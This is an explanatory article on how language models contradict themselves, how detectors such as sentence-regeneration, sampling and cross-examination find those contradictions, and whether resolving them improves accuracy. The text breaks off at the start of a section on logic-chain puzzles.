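# Self-contradiction in language models: how it is detected, and whether confronting a model with it improves reliability

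## What it means for a language model to contradict itself

A language model is a computer program that writes text one word or part of a word at a time. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. A model contradicts itself when it makes two claims about the same thing, under the same conditions, that cannot both be true. At least one of the claims must be false, and a reader can tell this without knowing anything about the subject. Looking for contradictions is therefore a way to find errors when nobody has the right answer to hand. Some researchers also confront a model with its own conflicting claims and require it to deal with them. Confrontation may lead to more true answers, or it may only hide the conflict and leave the error in place.

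### Why one model gives conflicting answers

At every step, a language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities, a process called sampling. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks less likely pieces. Two runs on the same question can diverge at a single word and end with different answers. Setting the temperature to 0, which makes the software always pick the most likely piece, does not fully remove the variation. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* attributes most of the remaining variation to server load. A server handles many users' requests in one batch, and the batch's size changes the order in which the hardware adds numbers, which slightly changes the rounding.

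Ordinary training does little to discourage self-contradiction directly. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that the usual training objectives score one answer at a time. In supervised training, the objective is a sum of terms log p(y | x), where x is an input, y is the desired output and p(y | x) is the probability the model gives to y. Reinforcement learning uses a reward instead of a desired output, but the reward still scores a single output to a single input. Neither objective has a term that compares the answers to two related questions. Pres and colleagues grant that consistency can still emerge if the training data are broad enough, but they doubt that adding more data will be sufficient, because developers have already used most of the text that is easy to get.

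### A strict definition

The most exact criteria come from Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Correctness*. They built a benchmark of 2,415 questions about images and needed a rule by which an automated judge, itself a language model, could mark contradictions in the answers. Under their rule a "hard contradiction" requires two specific passages that meet all of these conditions:

- Both concern the same object, quantity or conclusion.
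- Both hold under the same conditions, at the same time and by the same convention of measurement.
- They cannot both be true.
- The answer neither withdraws one of them nor presents it as a mere alternative, so that both still stand at the end.

The rule excludes some things that look like contradictions, including corrected slips and hedges such as "possibly late Shang, though early Western Zhou cannot be ruled out". It also excludes answers that are entirely wrong but consistent with themselves.

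The second condition matters most. Suppose an answer says in one sentence that a cup is to the left of a doll and in another that it is to the right. Both sentences can be true if the first describes the scene from the viewer's position and the second from the position of the doll, which faces the viewer. If the answer never mentions a viewpoint, a judge has to guess whether the model used two viewpoints or made a mistake.

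*An Investigation of Model Coherence* (Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues, 2026) gives two further reasons why a perfectly coherent model might give conflicting answers. The question may be ambiguous, so that the model interprets it differently on different runs, or the model may be indifferent between the answers. In one line of experiments, researchers forced models to choose which nation's citizens to save and interpreted the choices as preferences. When Khan and colleagues (2025) added a neutral option, GPT-4o chose it in every comparison, which suggests that some of the earlier choices expressed no preference. Graham and colleagues therefore wrote 175 short questions that have one plain reading and are either high-stakes or have a clear-cut good answer. They also used a wider definition, counting two responses as incompatible if no single agent could sincerely stand behind both. This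 covers conflicting advice and self-descriptions as well as conflicting facts.

### Where contradictions occur

In the simplest case, a model contradicts itself within one text. For example, it might count six circles in a picture and then list three on the left and four on the right, which makes seven. Wang and colleagues use this example in the instructions to their judge.

Some contradictions show up only when a model is asked the same question more than once. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) give the example of a model asked what the drug sotorasib targets. Under identical instructions, the model sometimes answers correctly with the KRAS protein carrying the mutation G12C, and sometimes incorrectly with G12D. They call arbitrary errors like this "confabulations", to distinguish them from errors that a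 model repeats every time because its training data contained them. Novikova, Anderson and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency in Language Models*, warn that a high temperature can inflate the count of such contradictions, since it makes the model produce words it normally wouldn't.

Contradictions can also appear in a third place, between a model's answers to logically related questions. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River, in India, lies south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It answered No in 198 of 200 runs. When they swapped the two names, it still answered No in 126 of 200. Its reasoning compared hemispheres in the first case, but in the second it dismissed "south of" as meaningless for places on different continents. The questions differ only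 in word order, so nothing in them justifies treating the answers as following two conventions, as the two views of the doll do. To check this directly, Arcuschin and colleagues repeated the test on pairs of places with almost the same longitude, where "south of" is hard to misread, and the pattern persisted across six models.

Some contradictions appear only when three claims are considered together. *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (Lin, Tao and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that puts point A to the left of B, B to the left of C, and C between A and B. Any two of these claims can be true together, but the first two place B in the middle, which contradicts the third. A check that compares claims only in pairs would miss this. In the same study, DeepSeek-R1 made one person both a great-grandfather and a grandmother when working out a family tree.

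Salla, Amancherla and Saravanan (2026) define contradiction for any number of claims in *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning*. They translate a set of premises and all of a model's answers into logical formulas. The set of formulas is consistent if it is satisfiable, meaning that all the formulas could be true at once. A contradiction arises at the answer that makes a satisfiable set unsatisfiable.

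A model's final answer can also contradict its reasoning. For example, a worked solution might derive x = 3, confirm it by substitution, and then end with x = 5. Arcuschin and colleagues found a related contradiction that they call answer flipping, in which the model's reasoning stays the same when they reverse the question, but its final Yes or No doesn't reverse to match.

Contradictions between turns of a conversation are often the hardest to identify. *RankJudge* (2026), which generates test conversations for automated judges, includes deliberately subtle contradictions, such as an assistant calling something the "primary factor" and, some turns later, "one of several factors". This pair would probably not qualify under Wang and colleagues' criteria, since a cause can be the primary factor and still be one of several. Two different departure times for the same train on the same day, such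 as 9:10 in the second reply and 9:40 in the fifth, would clearly qualify.

Self-contradiction is different from a conflict between a model and someone else. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) repeats a division from Xu and colleagues (2024): a document supplied to a model may contradict what the model learned in training, two documents may contradict each other, or the learned knowledge may itself be inconsistent. Only the last is self-contradiction. A document or an objecting user can bring new evidence, and the model may be right to change its answer in response. When a model makes two conflicting claims on the same evidence, new evidence can't justify the difference. A user's opinion can still lead a model to contradict itself. If a model gives one answer to a user who voices an opinion and the opposite answer to a user who voices none, the two answers contradict each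 other, whatever either user thinks.

### Consistency, accuracy and confidence

A model is consistent if its claims don't contradict each other, whether or not they are true. Its accuracy is the share of its claims that are true. Lin and colleagues illustrate the difference with an imaginary model that places every country at the North Pole and gives each an area of one square metre, without contradicting itself. Confidence is the probability that a model attaches to its answers. The table shows four invented models answering the same four questions. Models B, C and D each differ from model A in only one respect.

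| Question or measure | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the Nile longer than the Rhine? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Is the Rhine longer than the Nile? | No | Yes | No | No |
| Is Everest higher than Mont Blanc? | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Is Mont Blanc higher than Everest? | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Consistent? | Yes | **No** | Yes | Yes |
| Accuracy | 50% | 50% | **100%** | 50% |
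| Confidence in each answer | 80% | 80% | 80% | **50%** |

Turning model B into model A removes both contradictions but leaves the number of true answers at two. Salla and colleagues got a similar result when they repaired conflicting answers. The share of fully consistent sets rose from 0.56 to 0.94, while accuracy on single questions barely changed.

Reliability means being accurate and having confidence that matches that accuracy, and none of the four models has both. Model C is always right, but its confidence is too low. Model D's confidence matches its accuracy, but its answers are no better than chance.

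Novikova and colleagues found no commonly agreed definition of consistency, and "self-consistency" is even more ambiguous. Lin and colleagues use it to mean the absence of contradiction, while many other papers use it for a technique in which a model answers one question several times and the majority answer is chosen. "Sample agreement" is a clearer name for what this technique relies on, the share of repeated answers that coincide. A model with high sample agreement on each question can still contradict itself across questions, because each question gets a separate vote.

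Three measures recur in the experiments. Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. A well-calibrated model is right on 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence. AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen incorrect one. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 means the scores carry no information. AUROC depends only on the ranking, so a model that attached 99% confidence to every right answer and 98% to every wrong one would score 1 despite being badly calibrated. F1 is used for tests that flag cases, such as contradiction detectors, and is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged cases that are real) and recall (the share of real cases that are flagged). For example, one of the judges that Wang and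 colleagues tried had a recall of 69.8% on contradictions but a precision of 48.8%, meaning that about half its alarms were false, which gives an F1 of 57.4%.

### Four responses to a contradiction

A model, or a program working on its output, can do four things about the earlier answer that counts six circles and then lists three and four.

The model can flag the conflict by adding a note that the total does not match the list. This warns the reader but leaves both numbers unchanged.

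A model can remove a contradiction by deleting a claim. If an answer says "There are six circles" but includes a list that contradicts that number, deleting the list makes the answer consistent. The number six is as likely to be true as before, but the reader can no longer see that something was wrong.

A model that lists seven items but states a different total can resolve the contradiction by, for instance, keeping the list and changing the total to seven. This helps if seven is right, but a contradiction guarantees only that at least one of the claims is false, and both may be.

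Or it can reconsider the question and count the circles again. If there are eight, only this response can find them.

Evaluations differ in what a model must do after contradicting itself. In *AbductionBench* (2026), a benchmark for inferring explanations from evidence, a later reasoning step only has to acknowledge the conflict or resolve it. Wang and colleagues' judge requires the answer to drop one claim, select the other or separate the conditions under which each holds. A retraction, in which the model states outright that its earlier claim was wrong, satisfies both evaluations, but neither requires the model to check the evidence again. A model that has counted both six and seven objects in a picture can retract one number after recounting or by simply choosing the other, and the corrected sentence reads the same either way.

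## What logic and probability guarantee, and what they do not

A contradiction proves that a model has made an error but does not show which claim is wrong. The case for confronting the model with the contradiction therefore needs further premises:

1. Of two contradictory claims, at least one is false.
2. The pair that a detector has flagged really is contradictory.
3. The model has some sign of which claim is false, such as lower confidence in it.
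4. Reasoning about the conflict adds to that sign.
5. The revised answer reports the outcome of that reasoning.

If all five conditions hold, the revised answer should be more likely to be true than the original. Logic settles only the first. The other four depend on the particular detector and model, so only experiments can establish them.

Flagging a conflict requires only the first two premises. To do better than guess which claim is true, a model also needs some sign that favors one of them. If it has none at the start, it may still find one by checking the evidence again.

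A model can be good at recognising contradictions without being good at recognising falsehoods. Mündler, He and colleagues (2023), in *Self-contradictory Hallucinations of Large Language Models*, tested ChatGPT on both tasks using text it had written itself. It reached an F1 of 85.4% when it judged whether two sentences contradicted each other, but only 14.2% when it judged whether a single sentence was factually correct. ChatGPT might still choose well between two conflicting sentences, since comparing them may be easier than judging one alone.

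### Both claims can be false

The first premise follows from the law of non-contradiction, by which a statement and its negation are never both true. By the law of excluded middle, at least one of them is true. Suber, in *Non-Contradiction and Excluded Middle*, summarizes the two laws as "not both" and "not neither".

Excluded middle applies only to a statement and its exact negation. Many of the contradictions that models produce are looser pairs that logicians call contraries, which cannot both be true but can both be false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of "He is happy" and "He is sad", which are both false of a man who feels neither. ChatGPT produced such a pair about William T. Freeman, a computer scientist at MIT, giving his birth year as 1955 in one sentence and 1960 in another. According to Wikipedia, he was born in 1957, so choosing either sentence would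 still leave the model with the wrong year.

In the experiments of Mündler and colleagues, annotators judged both sentences false in 63.1% of ChatGPT's contradictions. An earlier version of the paper gives a similar count, 133 out of 200. These figures describe a 2023 model and may be too high even for that model, because the annotators marked a sentence as non-factual whenever they found no text online to support it. They could not check 35.2% of ChatGPT's contradictions against online text, so unverifiable pairs could account for more than half of the 63.1%. Even so, a procedure that can only choose between the two contradictory claims would often have had no true claim to choose.

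### Does removing a conflict reduce falsehood?

If a model can't identify which claim is false, it could remove whatever is in conflict, but this doesn't always remove a falsehood from the text. Mündler and colleagues state that it strictly reduces the amount of non-factual content. At least one of the two conflicting sentences is false, but only one of them is in the text that the user receives. Their program generates the other afterwards as a check, by prompting the model to write the same sentence again from the same context. If only the check sentence is false, the edit removes something true.

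In their PlayStation 4 example, the edit happened to remove a false claim. ChatGPT had written that the console "is the eighth generation of consoles in the PlayStation series". It is actually the fourth in that series, and belongs to the eighth generation of home consoles from all manufacturers. The check sentence correctly called it the fourth, but the edit did not add this because the instructions allowed the new sentence to contain only information from the original. The edited text gave only the release year, 2013.

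The opposite happened with a sentence about the television series *Black Mirror*. Vicuna-13B, a small open model, had correctly written that the series began on Channel 4 in 2011 and later moved to Netflix. The check sentence wrongly placed the 2011 debut on Netflix. The edit kept the move to Netflix but deleted the Channel 4 debut, which was true. Mündler and colleagues argue that the edit still helps, because the contradiction revealed that the model was uncertain. A correct claim that a model would not reliably repeat is indeed weak evidence for a reader, but deleting it did not remove any falsehood from the text.

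Their measure of lost information would not register this loss, because it counts a sentence as informative if it triggers no contradiction. The original *Black Mirror* sentence triggered one, so it did not count, but the shortened version can count as newly informative.

If both sentences are false in 63.1% of cases, exactly one is false in the other 36.9%. Assuming that the delivered sentence is the true one in half of these, about 18% of such edits would damage a true sentence and 82% would affect a false one. The split may not be even, since the program generated the delivered text at temperature 1 and ChatGPT's check sentences at temperature 0. Under this assumption, deletion would probably improve a text by ChatGPT, but this is not guaranteed.

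If both contradictory claims appear in the delivered text and the editor removes both, the number of false claims is guaranteed to fall by at least one. Accuracy, the share of claims that are true, can still fall. In a text with three true claims and seven false ones, removing one of each lowers accuracy from 30% to 25%. In a text with eight true claims and two false ones, the same edit raises it from 80% to 87.5%.

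### What a contradiction does to the probabilities

Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.6 to the claim that a bridge opened in 1931, and 0.3 to the claim that it opened in 1936. Until it detects that the claims conflict, it treats them as independent and gives a probability of 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 to both being true. Once it detects the conflict, it has to rule out this case and divide the probabilities of the other cases by 0.82 so that they add up to 1.

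| Outcome | Before the model notices | After ruling out "both" | If the second claim is the exact negation of the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both true | 0.18 | 0 | 0 |
| Only the first true | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.78 |
| Only the second true | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| Neither true | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0 |

Both claims have become less probable. The first has dropped from 0.6 to 0.51 and the second from 0.3 to 0.15, while the chance that the bridge opened in some other year has risen from 0.28 to 0.34. A model that responds to the conflict by stating 1931 without qualification is right only about half the time, even if its original probabilities were sound.

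In the last column, the second claim is instead "the bridge did not open in 1931". "Neither" is now also impossible, which raises the probability of the first claim to 0.78. In this case, the conflict makes the model more confident in the claim it already gave the higher probability.

The shift in favour of the first claim comes entirely from the starting probabilities. If the model had given 0.6 to both years, each would end at 0.375, with 0.25 for "neither", and the calculation would give no reason to prefer either year. Probability theory can take account of evidence about which claim is false, but that evidence has to come from elsewhere.

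The result also depends on assuming independence. If a model's probabilities reflected from the start that a bridge opens only once, it could consistently assign 0.6 to 1931, 0.3 to 1936 and 0.1 to all other years combined, and none of these would need revising.

### A guarantee about scores

Removing an inconsistency is certain to help in one case, which involves incoherent probabilities. Probabilities are coherent if a single probability distribution could produce all of them. For example, the probabilities of a claim and its negation must add up to 1. Hess and Levine (2024), in *How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs*, present a theorem by Predd and colleagues that applies to any proper scoring rule, meaning a system of penalties under which forecasters do best on average by reporting what they really believe. Under any such rule, replacing incoherent probabilities with the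 nearest coherent ones lowers the total penalty whatever turns out to be true. The scoring rule determines which coherent probabilities count as nearest.

A model might give a probability of 0.6 to "the bridge opened in 1931" and 0.3 to "the bridge did not open in 1931". These add up to 0.9, but they should add up to 1. If the penalty is the squared error, the nearest coherent pair is 0.65 and 0.35.

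- If the bridge opened in 1931, the penalty falls from 0.4² + 0.3² = 0.25 to 0.35² + 0.35² = 0.245.
- If it did not, the penalty falls from 0.6² + 0.7² = 0.85 to 0.65² + 0.65² = 0.845.

The model gains 0.005 either way. The gain is much larger when the conflict is worse. A model that assigns a probability of 0.9 to both a claim and its negation should lower each to 0.5, which cuts its penalty from 0.82 to 0.5 whether the claim is true or false.

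But a better score doesn't mean more correct answers. In the first example, the model favours 1931 both before and after the repair. If 1931 is wrong, the repair has made the model slightly more confident in a false claim, and the total improves only because its estimate for the negation improves by more.

The theorem also covers only the move to the nearest coherent probabilities. A model that simply asserts 1931 has in effect moved to 1 and 0, which are also coherent. Its penalty is then 0 if it is right and 2 if it is wrong, compared with 0.85 before. Many written answers resolve a conflict this way, by keeping one claim and dropping the other, and the theorem does not guarantee that this lowers the penalty.

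### Why consistency is weaker than truth

The imaginary model that places every country at the North Pole is consistent but wrong. There are usually far more consistent sets of answers than correct ones. For example, ten unrelated yes-or-no questions have 1,024 possible sets of answers, all consistent, but only one is entirely true. Links between the questions rule out some of the false sets, but rarely all of them.

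Consistency can nevertheless be evidence of truth. Many philosophers treat the coherence of a set of beliefs as an indication that they are true, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*. For language models, the question is when consistency indicates truth.

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, give a mathematical answer for a broader notion of coherence. They call a set of answers coherent to the extent that a reference model finds the answers predictable from one another. The reference model, or prior, is typically one that has only learned to predict text. The coherence of answers a₁, a₂, a₃ and so on is

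log₂ P(a₁) + log₂ P(a₂ | a₁) + log₂ P(a₃ | a₁, a₂) + …

which under ideal conditions equals the logarithm of their joint probability. Coherence is never positive, and values closer to zero mean that the answers fit together better. The most coherent set need not consist of the individually likeliest answers. In one of their examples, ketchup is a more popular sauce for fries than mayonnaise, with a probability of 0.35 against 0.3. But everyone who puts mayonnaise on fries also puts it on burgers, so "mayonnaise for both" has a joint probability of 0.3, while ketchup on fries with mustard on burgers has only 0.175.

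Qiu and colleagues then consider a learner that has N questions with known answers and picks the set of answers that best combines a good fit to these with high coherence. With probability 1 − δ, its accuracy is at least

1 − √((2G + 2 log₂(1/δ)) / N), where G = −2 × (coherence of the true answers) + log₂ e.

The bound is therefore useful only if the prior already gives the true answers high probability in light of one another. For example, with 100 questions, 100 known answers drawn at random from them, and δ = 0.05, the formula guarantees an accuracy of about 58% if the prior gives each true answer a probability of 0.99 given the others. If that probability is 0.5, the bound is negative and guarantees nothing.

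Qiu and colleagues conclude from a related bound that the best prior is the one closest to the process that generates the true answers. They acknowledge that the result concerns a guaranteed minimum in bad cases, and that a method with the best minimum can still do worse than others in typical cases. The proof also assumes that the learner has some known answers to fit. They only conjecture that coherence alone can take the place of known answers, and a model confronted with its own contradiction usually has only coherence to guide it.

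Some of their experiments are encouraging. They had GPT-5 write honest solutions to groups of about five related maths problems, and deceptive ones meant to be "incorrect but convincing". A very small model (0.6 billion parameters) then scored the solutions. When it scored them one at a time, it gave the deceptive solutions higher probability than the honest ones. But the honest solutions did more to make one another predictable, and this measure separated the two kinds much better. A plausible reason is that each false solution has to avoid different truths, so the false solutions don't support each other. The test used deliberate falsehoods, however, and a model that made the same mistake in every problem in a group might well produce wrong solutions that also make one another predictable.

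A conspiracy theory can also be coherent. Qiu and colleagues reply to this objection that the prior was trained on a vast amount of text, so theories contradicting that text start with a low coherence score. They leave open whether this is enough to single out the truth. They also warn that pursuing coherence can reduce accuracy by any amount when the questions are far from anything the prior has learned. Their reply works only if training on mixed text makes a model favour true claims.

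### Random errors and rule-governed errors

Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested whether it does. He trained small models from scratch on maths problems in which correct and incorrect solutions were equally common, and varied only the kind of error. In some training sets the errors were random. In others, every wrong solution to a given type of problem followed the same false rule, so the errors formed a coherent system.

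In one series of runs, Krestnikov used between one and ten false rules for each type of problem and drew one at random for each wrong solution. He measured the results in two ways. Pair accuracy is the share of cases in which the model finds the correct solution more probable, per unit of text, than one particular wrong solution. The aggregate share compares the correct solution with all the wrong ones together:

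P(correct) / (P(correct) + sum of P(wrong) over every possible wrong solution)

| False rules per type of problem | Pair accuracy | Aggregate share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.0% | 47.9% |
| 2 | 79.1% | 47.8% |
| 3 | 83.1% | 41.8% |
| 5 | 86.1% | 41.9% |
| 10 | 90.1% | 38.7% |

A model can reach perfect pair accuracy without preferring the truth, merely by copying the frequencies in its training data. With ten false rules, such a model gives 50% to the correct solution and about 5% to each wrong one, so the correct solution is more probable in every pairwise comparison. The first version of Krestnikov's paper suggested that models recognise the truth once the errors stop agreeing with each other, or drew a similar conclusion, which Krestnikov later withdrew. For a model that copies frequencies, the correct solution's aggregate share stays at 50% however many false rules there are, and in the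 experiment the share never rose above that. Krestnikov doesn't interpret its decline to 38.7% as a growing preference for falsehood, because adding up more wrong solutions also includes more of the model's stray uncertainty.

Larger models did show a small preference for the truth when the errors were random. At 86 million parameters, the correct solution had an aggregate share of 59.0% against random errors and 48.8% against errors that followed a single coherent rule (49.3% when the compared solutions were equally long). Krestnikov found the same contrast in models of up to 3 billion parameters, with shares of about 55% to 57% for random errors and about 50% for a coherent rule. The truth was also preferred over one false rule of a different design, which corrupted only the first multiplication in a solution, and he has no explanation for this. He makes no claims about commercial models,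 which are far larger than those he tested.

Scattered errors also help without any preference for the truth. If the wrong solutions split their half of the probability among themselves, the correct one can be the most probable without its own probability increasing. When the 86-million-parameter models wrote solutions by choosing the most probable continuation at each step, those trained with random errors solved 52.8% of new problems, and those trained with a coherent rule solved 35.5%. The same effect is one reason why agreement among samples can indicate the right answer, but it stops working when the wrong answers match.

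These results bear on whether a model confronted with a contradiction can tell which claim is false. A model trained on either kind of data would probably contradict itself if asked the same problem repeatedly, since it has learned both correct and incorrect solutions. After training with random errors, its probabilities slightly favour the correct solution. If the errors instead follow a coherent rule and are as common as correct solutions, its probabilities give almost no indication of which is correct. When the false rule is more common, the model favours the false solution. Models preferred it in 72% of pairs when 60% of the solutions in the training data followed the false rule, and in 90% of pairs when 80% did. Because such a model already favours the false solution, it would become more consistent by giving up its correct answers.

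## How contradictions are found, and how often detection fails

A fact usually appears only once in a model's text, so most methods for detecting self-contradiction have the model generate a second claim about the same fact and then compare the two. The methods differ in how they obtain the second claim and how they decide whether the two claims contradict each other.

### Writing the same sentence twice

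Mündler and colleagues built a detector and an editor mostly from short prompts. ChatGPT gave two wrong birth years for the computer scientist William T. Freeman, and its description of him shows how the steps work together.

1. ChatGPT describes Freeman. One of its sentences is "He was born on August 15, 1955, in the United States."
2. A small language model breaks this sentence into a triple of subject, relation and object: "He", "was born", and the date.
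3. The program hides the object. It shows ChatGPT the start of the description and asks for a next sentence that fills the gap in "He; was born; _". ChatGPT writes "He was born in 1960."
4. An analyser model, which may be ChatGPT again, receives the start of the description and both sentences. It first explains whether they contradict each other and then answers Yes or No. Here it answers Yes.
5. The analyser rewrites the original sentence without the conflicting information: "William T. Freeman was born in the United States."
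6. The program goes through the whole text three times in this way. It then deletes any sentence that the analyser still considers contradictory.

The gap in the third step controls how much freedom ChatGPT has, because the model changes the subject when given too much and repeats itself when given too little. Mündler and colleagues exposed contradictions in 5.1% of ChatGPT's sentences when they simply asked it to continue the text, 0.2% when they asked it to rephrase the original sentence, and 17.7% when they used the gap. The 17.7% figure therefore depends on the prompt as well as the model, and another prompt might expose more.

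Random sampling explains few of the contradictions. The analyser flagged 18.3% of ChatGPT's sentences when the original text was generated at temperature 1, and 17.4% at temperature 0. Most of the contradictions probably come from the change of prompt. For example, ChatGPT gives one date when writing a biography and another when filling in a gap.

The analyser also does better if it explains its reasoning before giving a verdict. ChatGPT recognised 65.4% of the contradictory pairs when it had to answer Yes or No immediately, and 83.2% when it explained first. The share of false alarms stayed about the same.

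### Results from 2023

The main test used 30 subjects with Wikipedia articles, including Homer Simpson and the constellation Perseus. Four models described each subject three times, and two annotators labelled every pair of sentences by hand. ChatGPT was the analyser for all four.

| Model that wrote the text | Sentences with a contradiction | Contradictions that annotators could not check online | Precision of detection | Recall of detection | Contradictions removed |
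|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 15.7% | 27.5% | 80.1% | 79.7% | 76.3% |
| ChatGPT | 17.7% | 35.2% | 84.2% | 83.2% | 89.5% |
| Llama 2 70B | 19.0% | 30.1% | 72.9% | 89.0% | 85.4% |
| Vicuna-13B | 22.9% | 20.5% | 74.4% | 83.2% | 82.7% |

All four models are long out of date, so the table shows how well detection worked in 2023. The F1 was around 80% in every row, and between about a sixth and a quarter of the flagged pairs were false alarms, depending on the row. GPT-4, the strongest model, contradicted itself least, but Mündler and colleagues found that its contradictions were often subtler and harder to identify.

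Recall overstates the share of errors detected because it covers only the pairs that the program had already generated. If ChatGPT had written 1955 again in the gap, there would have been no contradictory pair to find, and the wrong year would not have counted as a miss.

The best argument for the method is that it found contradictions nobody could check online, which a program that looks facts up would have missed. Giving a model documents before it answers also prevents only some contradictions. On 1,500 short factual questions, the analyser flagged 18.2% of ChatGPT's answers when the model relied on memory and 12.7% when it was given retrieved text. Contradictions often remained where that text was irrelevant or lacked the answer.

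A weak analyser misses most contradictions. Vicuna-13B detected only 25.1% of those in ChatGPT's text. In one case, one sentence said the musician Diane Arkenstone was born in Nebraska and another said California. Vicuna's answer was that the sentences did not conflict, because both places are US states and she might have moved later.

### What the edit costs

ChatGPT used an average of 259 tokens (words or parts of words) to write a description. Detection used 79 times as many tokens, and detection with editing used 90 times as many, which cost about five US cents at the time. Each prompt repeats the text before the sentence in question, so total prompt length grows with the square of the text's length.

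The edit also removes information, but the published measure does not show this loss. ChatGPT's edited texts kept 100.8% of their informative sentences, but the measure counts a shortened sentence the same as a complete one. For example, ChatGPT wrote that Skopje lies in the central part of North Macedonia, and its second sentence correctly placed the city in the north. The edited sentence mentions only that Skopje is on the Vardar River. As in the PlayStation 4 example, the model had produced the right answer and the edit did not use it. Another edited text, about the Canadian politician Thomas Chapais, no longer gives a date of birth or death, so a reader cannot tell when he lived, though some of the deleted details may have been false.

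Rewriting alone removed 69.3% of the contradictions in ChatGPT's text after one pass and 75.8% after three. Deleting the sentences that the analyser still flagged raised the total to 89.5%. Deleting every flagged sentence at the start would have removed 94.8% of the contradictions but kept only 89.4% of the informative sentences.

### Sentence pairs and repeated samples

An older way to judge a pair of sentences uses natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence entails, contradicts or is neutral to another. A classifier trained on pairs that people have labelled outputs a label without writing an explanation, so each comparison takes little compute. It can also compare sentences from anywhere in a text, whereas the procedure of Mündler and colleagues compares only two versions of the same sentence. But the number of possible pairs grows quickly with the length of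 the text, from 66 for 12 sentences to 4,950 for 100.

A classifier that sees only two sentences can misjudge them for lack of context. "He was born in 1955" and "He was born in 1960" contradict each other if both are about Freeman, but not if the second is about someone else. For this reason, Mündler and colleagues gave their analyser the preceding text. Comparing sentences in pairs also misses contradictions that appear only when three claims are combined, such as those that Lin and colleagues found in models' descriptions of points on a line.

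Other detectors compare many samples of the same answer. One of these, SelfCheckGPT, compares a sentence with alternatives from the same model. Mündler and colleagues tested their analyser against three versions of SelfCheckGPT, which compare sentences by word frequency, by similarity in meaning, or by whether they support the same answers to multiple-choice questions. The analyser recognised contradictory pairs better than all three. It also identified false sentences better when given the same 20 alternatives as SelfCheckGPT. Farquhar and colleagues combine sampling with natural language inference. They group the samples that entail one another and measure how widely the answers spread across the groups.

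Writing 20 alternatives takes about 20 times as much computation as writing the original, not counting the comparisons. The samples show how often a model gives each answer, which a single pair cannot do. But repeating one question does not reveal conflicts between answers to different questions. In *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026), which evaluates models that simulate survey respondents, a model called Scout repeats its answers about 93% of the time but gives contradictory responses to opposing personality items about 21% of the time. Human respondents do this too, though less often. Somebody who agrees with two opposite descriptions may mean that each fits on different occasions, so not all of these pairs would be contradictions under Wang and colleagues' strict definition.

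### Questions from a second model

A detector can also test a claim by questioning the model that made it. In *LM vs LM*, Cohen, Hamri and colleagues (2023) modelled their method on the cross-examination of a witness. An examiner model writes questions about a claim, and the examinee, the model that made the claim, answers them. The examiner may ask follow-up questions, for up to five turns in all, and then decides whether the claim is correct. The same model can be both examiner and examinee, under different prompts.

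In one example, the examinee claims that the Greek god of marriage is Hera. When the examiner asks who the Greek god of marriage is, the examinee names Hymenaeus. It also describes Hera as the goddess of marriage, childbirth and family. The examiner concludes that the original claim was wrong.

Cohen and colleagues tested the method on four sets of factual questions, using ChatGPT as both the examiner and the model being examined. When they took a majority vote over repeated examinations, the examiner rejected 75.8% to 84.0% of the false claims, depending on the set. Of the claims it rejected, 82.3% to 87.0% were false. Simply asking ChatGPT whether it was sure caught only 17.9% to 35.7% of the false claims.

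These scores measure how well the examiner detects errors, not specifically contradictions. The examiner may reject a claim because the examinee's answers conflict with it or because it conflicts with what the examiner learned in training, and the scores do not separate the two. The examinee also has access to the claim being checked, so its answers may be consistent with the claim even when it is false. The method needs several exchanges for each claim, and a long text can contain dozens of claims. Cohen and colleagues used only 1,000 questions from each set because large models were expensive to run.

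The examiner in this method can ask any question. *Cross-Examiner* (Villa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) instead derives its questions from a model's explanation of its answer. Its program extracts triples of subject, relation and object from the original question and the explanation, then selects those that mention one of the possible answers or share a term. A language model turns these into a yes-or-no question, and the program records the reply that would be consistent with the explanation. If the model under test replies differently, the program counts an inconsistency.

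In one example, a Jewish guest at a charity dinner is donating items for auction and a Sikh guest is handing out flyers. When asked which of them is giving, a model explains that the first is giving items and the second is giving information, then chooses the Sikh guest. The program generates one question about whether donating items implies giving them, which must be answered Yes if the explanation is right, and another about whether donating items is giving, which must be answered No if the final choice is right. A model can't sensibly give both answers, so the explanation does not support the choice.

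Villa and colleagues tried the method on 20 starting questions and had people grade the follow-up questions. Full marks required a clear yes-or-no question that could reveal a contradiction, along with the correct expected reply. In the best version, the language model Llama 3 both extracted the triples and wrote two questions per explanation. It earned full marks in 45.0% of its attempts and failed to produce a question or an expected reply in 30.0%. A language model working without triples failed this way in only 6.7% of its attempts and earned full marks in 38.3%, but 45.0% of its attempts were questions that could not reveal a contradiction. Villa and colleagues prefer failures to such questions because a program can discard failures automatically.

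They did not measure how many contradictions the questions caught, so nobody can compare the method directly with the other two. The method also works only if the model gives an explanation, and the questions can cover only what the program extracts from that explanation and the original question.

### Contradictions that models overlook

An analyser model has an easy task in one respect: the prompt asks it outright whether two sentences conflict. Models do worse when they have to notice a conflict for themselves. Islam, Ameen and Hamid (2026), in *The Logic Chain Breaking Point*, tested this on 16 open-weight models, which anyone can download. Their puzzles follow a simple pattern:

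- If A then B, if B then C, and so on up to F.
- A holds.
- C is false.
- Is F true?

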